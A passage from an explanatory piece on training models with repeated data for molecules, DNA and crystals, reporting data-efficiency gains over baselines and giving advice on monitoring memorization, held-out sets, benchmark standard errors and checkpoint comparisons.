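Satheesh and colleagues report the gain as the amount of unique data the baseline for each field would need to do equally well. It would need up to 56 times as much for molecules and 24 times as much for DNA and crystals. A 2.6% drop in loss can be equivalent to this much data when extra data lowers loss very slowly.

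Downstream results also improved. Without fine-tuning, the DNA models beat a scaled-down version of Evo 2, an established DNA model, trained on 40 times as much data. The crystal models matched a baseline trained on 15 to 24 times as much. After fine-tuning, the models beat the baselines in all three fields. The molecule models also beat NovoMolGen, which was trained on about 350 times as much data, on all eight tasks of a standard benchmark, and the DNA models matched HybriDNA with about 1/800 of its pre-training data.

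The outside models differ in design and training method as well as in amount of data, so comparisons with them don't measure the value of repetition alone. The baselines in each field are a fairer test. The recipe also takes a lot of compute, since the full ensemble runs 64 copies of the model for each prediction.

### What to monitor

To catch memorization early, a developer can log the loss on a fixed sample of the repeated documents alongside the loss on unseen documents from the same source. A small gap between the two doesn't rule out harm, because repeating text in consecutive blocks can close the gap while making the model worse.

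Held-out data must be free of copies and near-copies of the training data, and it should include a separate set for each important source. Relying on held-out loss from one general dataset can lead a developer to choose the wrong training data. In one experiment, researchers trained diffusion and next-token models on low-, medium- and high-quality web text and measured held-out loss on C4. The medium-quality text gave the lowest loss, but downstream scores improved with text quality.

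Downstream tests should run at several checkpoints, including one from the first epoch, so that a later decline has a clear starting point. The number of questions decides how small a change they can detect. For a test with *n* questions and accuracy *p*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a test score is 5 points for 100 questions, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A two-point drop is therefore no reason to stop training if the test has 100 questions, but it is a warning if the test has 10,000. Each checkpoint should be evaluated with both a linear probe and fine-tuning, because either score can fall without the other.

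Checkpoints from one long run are less useful for choosing the number of epochs, because the learning rate is still high in the middle of the run. Chai and Xiong warn that intermediate checkpoints can put training choices in the wrong order, and recommend comparing runs that have each completed their own learning-rate schedule. In the augmentation experiments, the researchers trained eight recipes to the end of the schedule. The last phase changed the best loss by at most 0.017 for seven of them. It lowered the loss by 0.086 for the eighth, which combined random replacement with predicting further ahead, and moved that recipe up the ranking.
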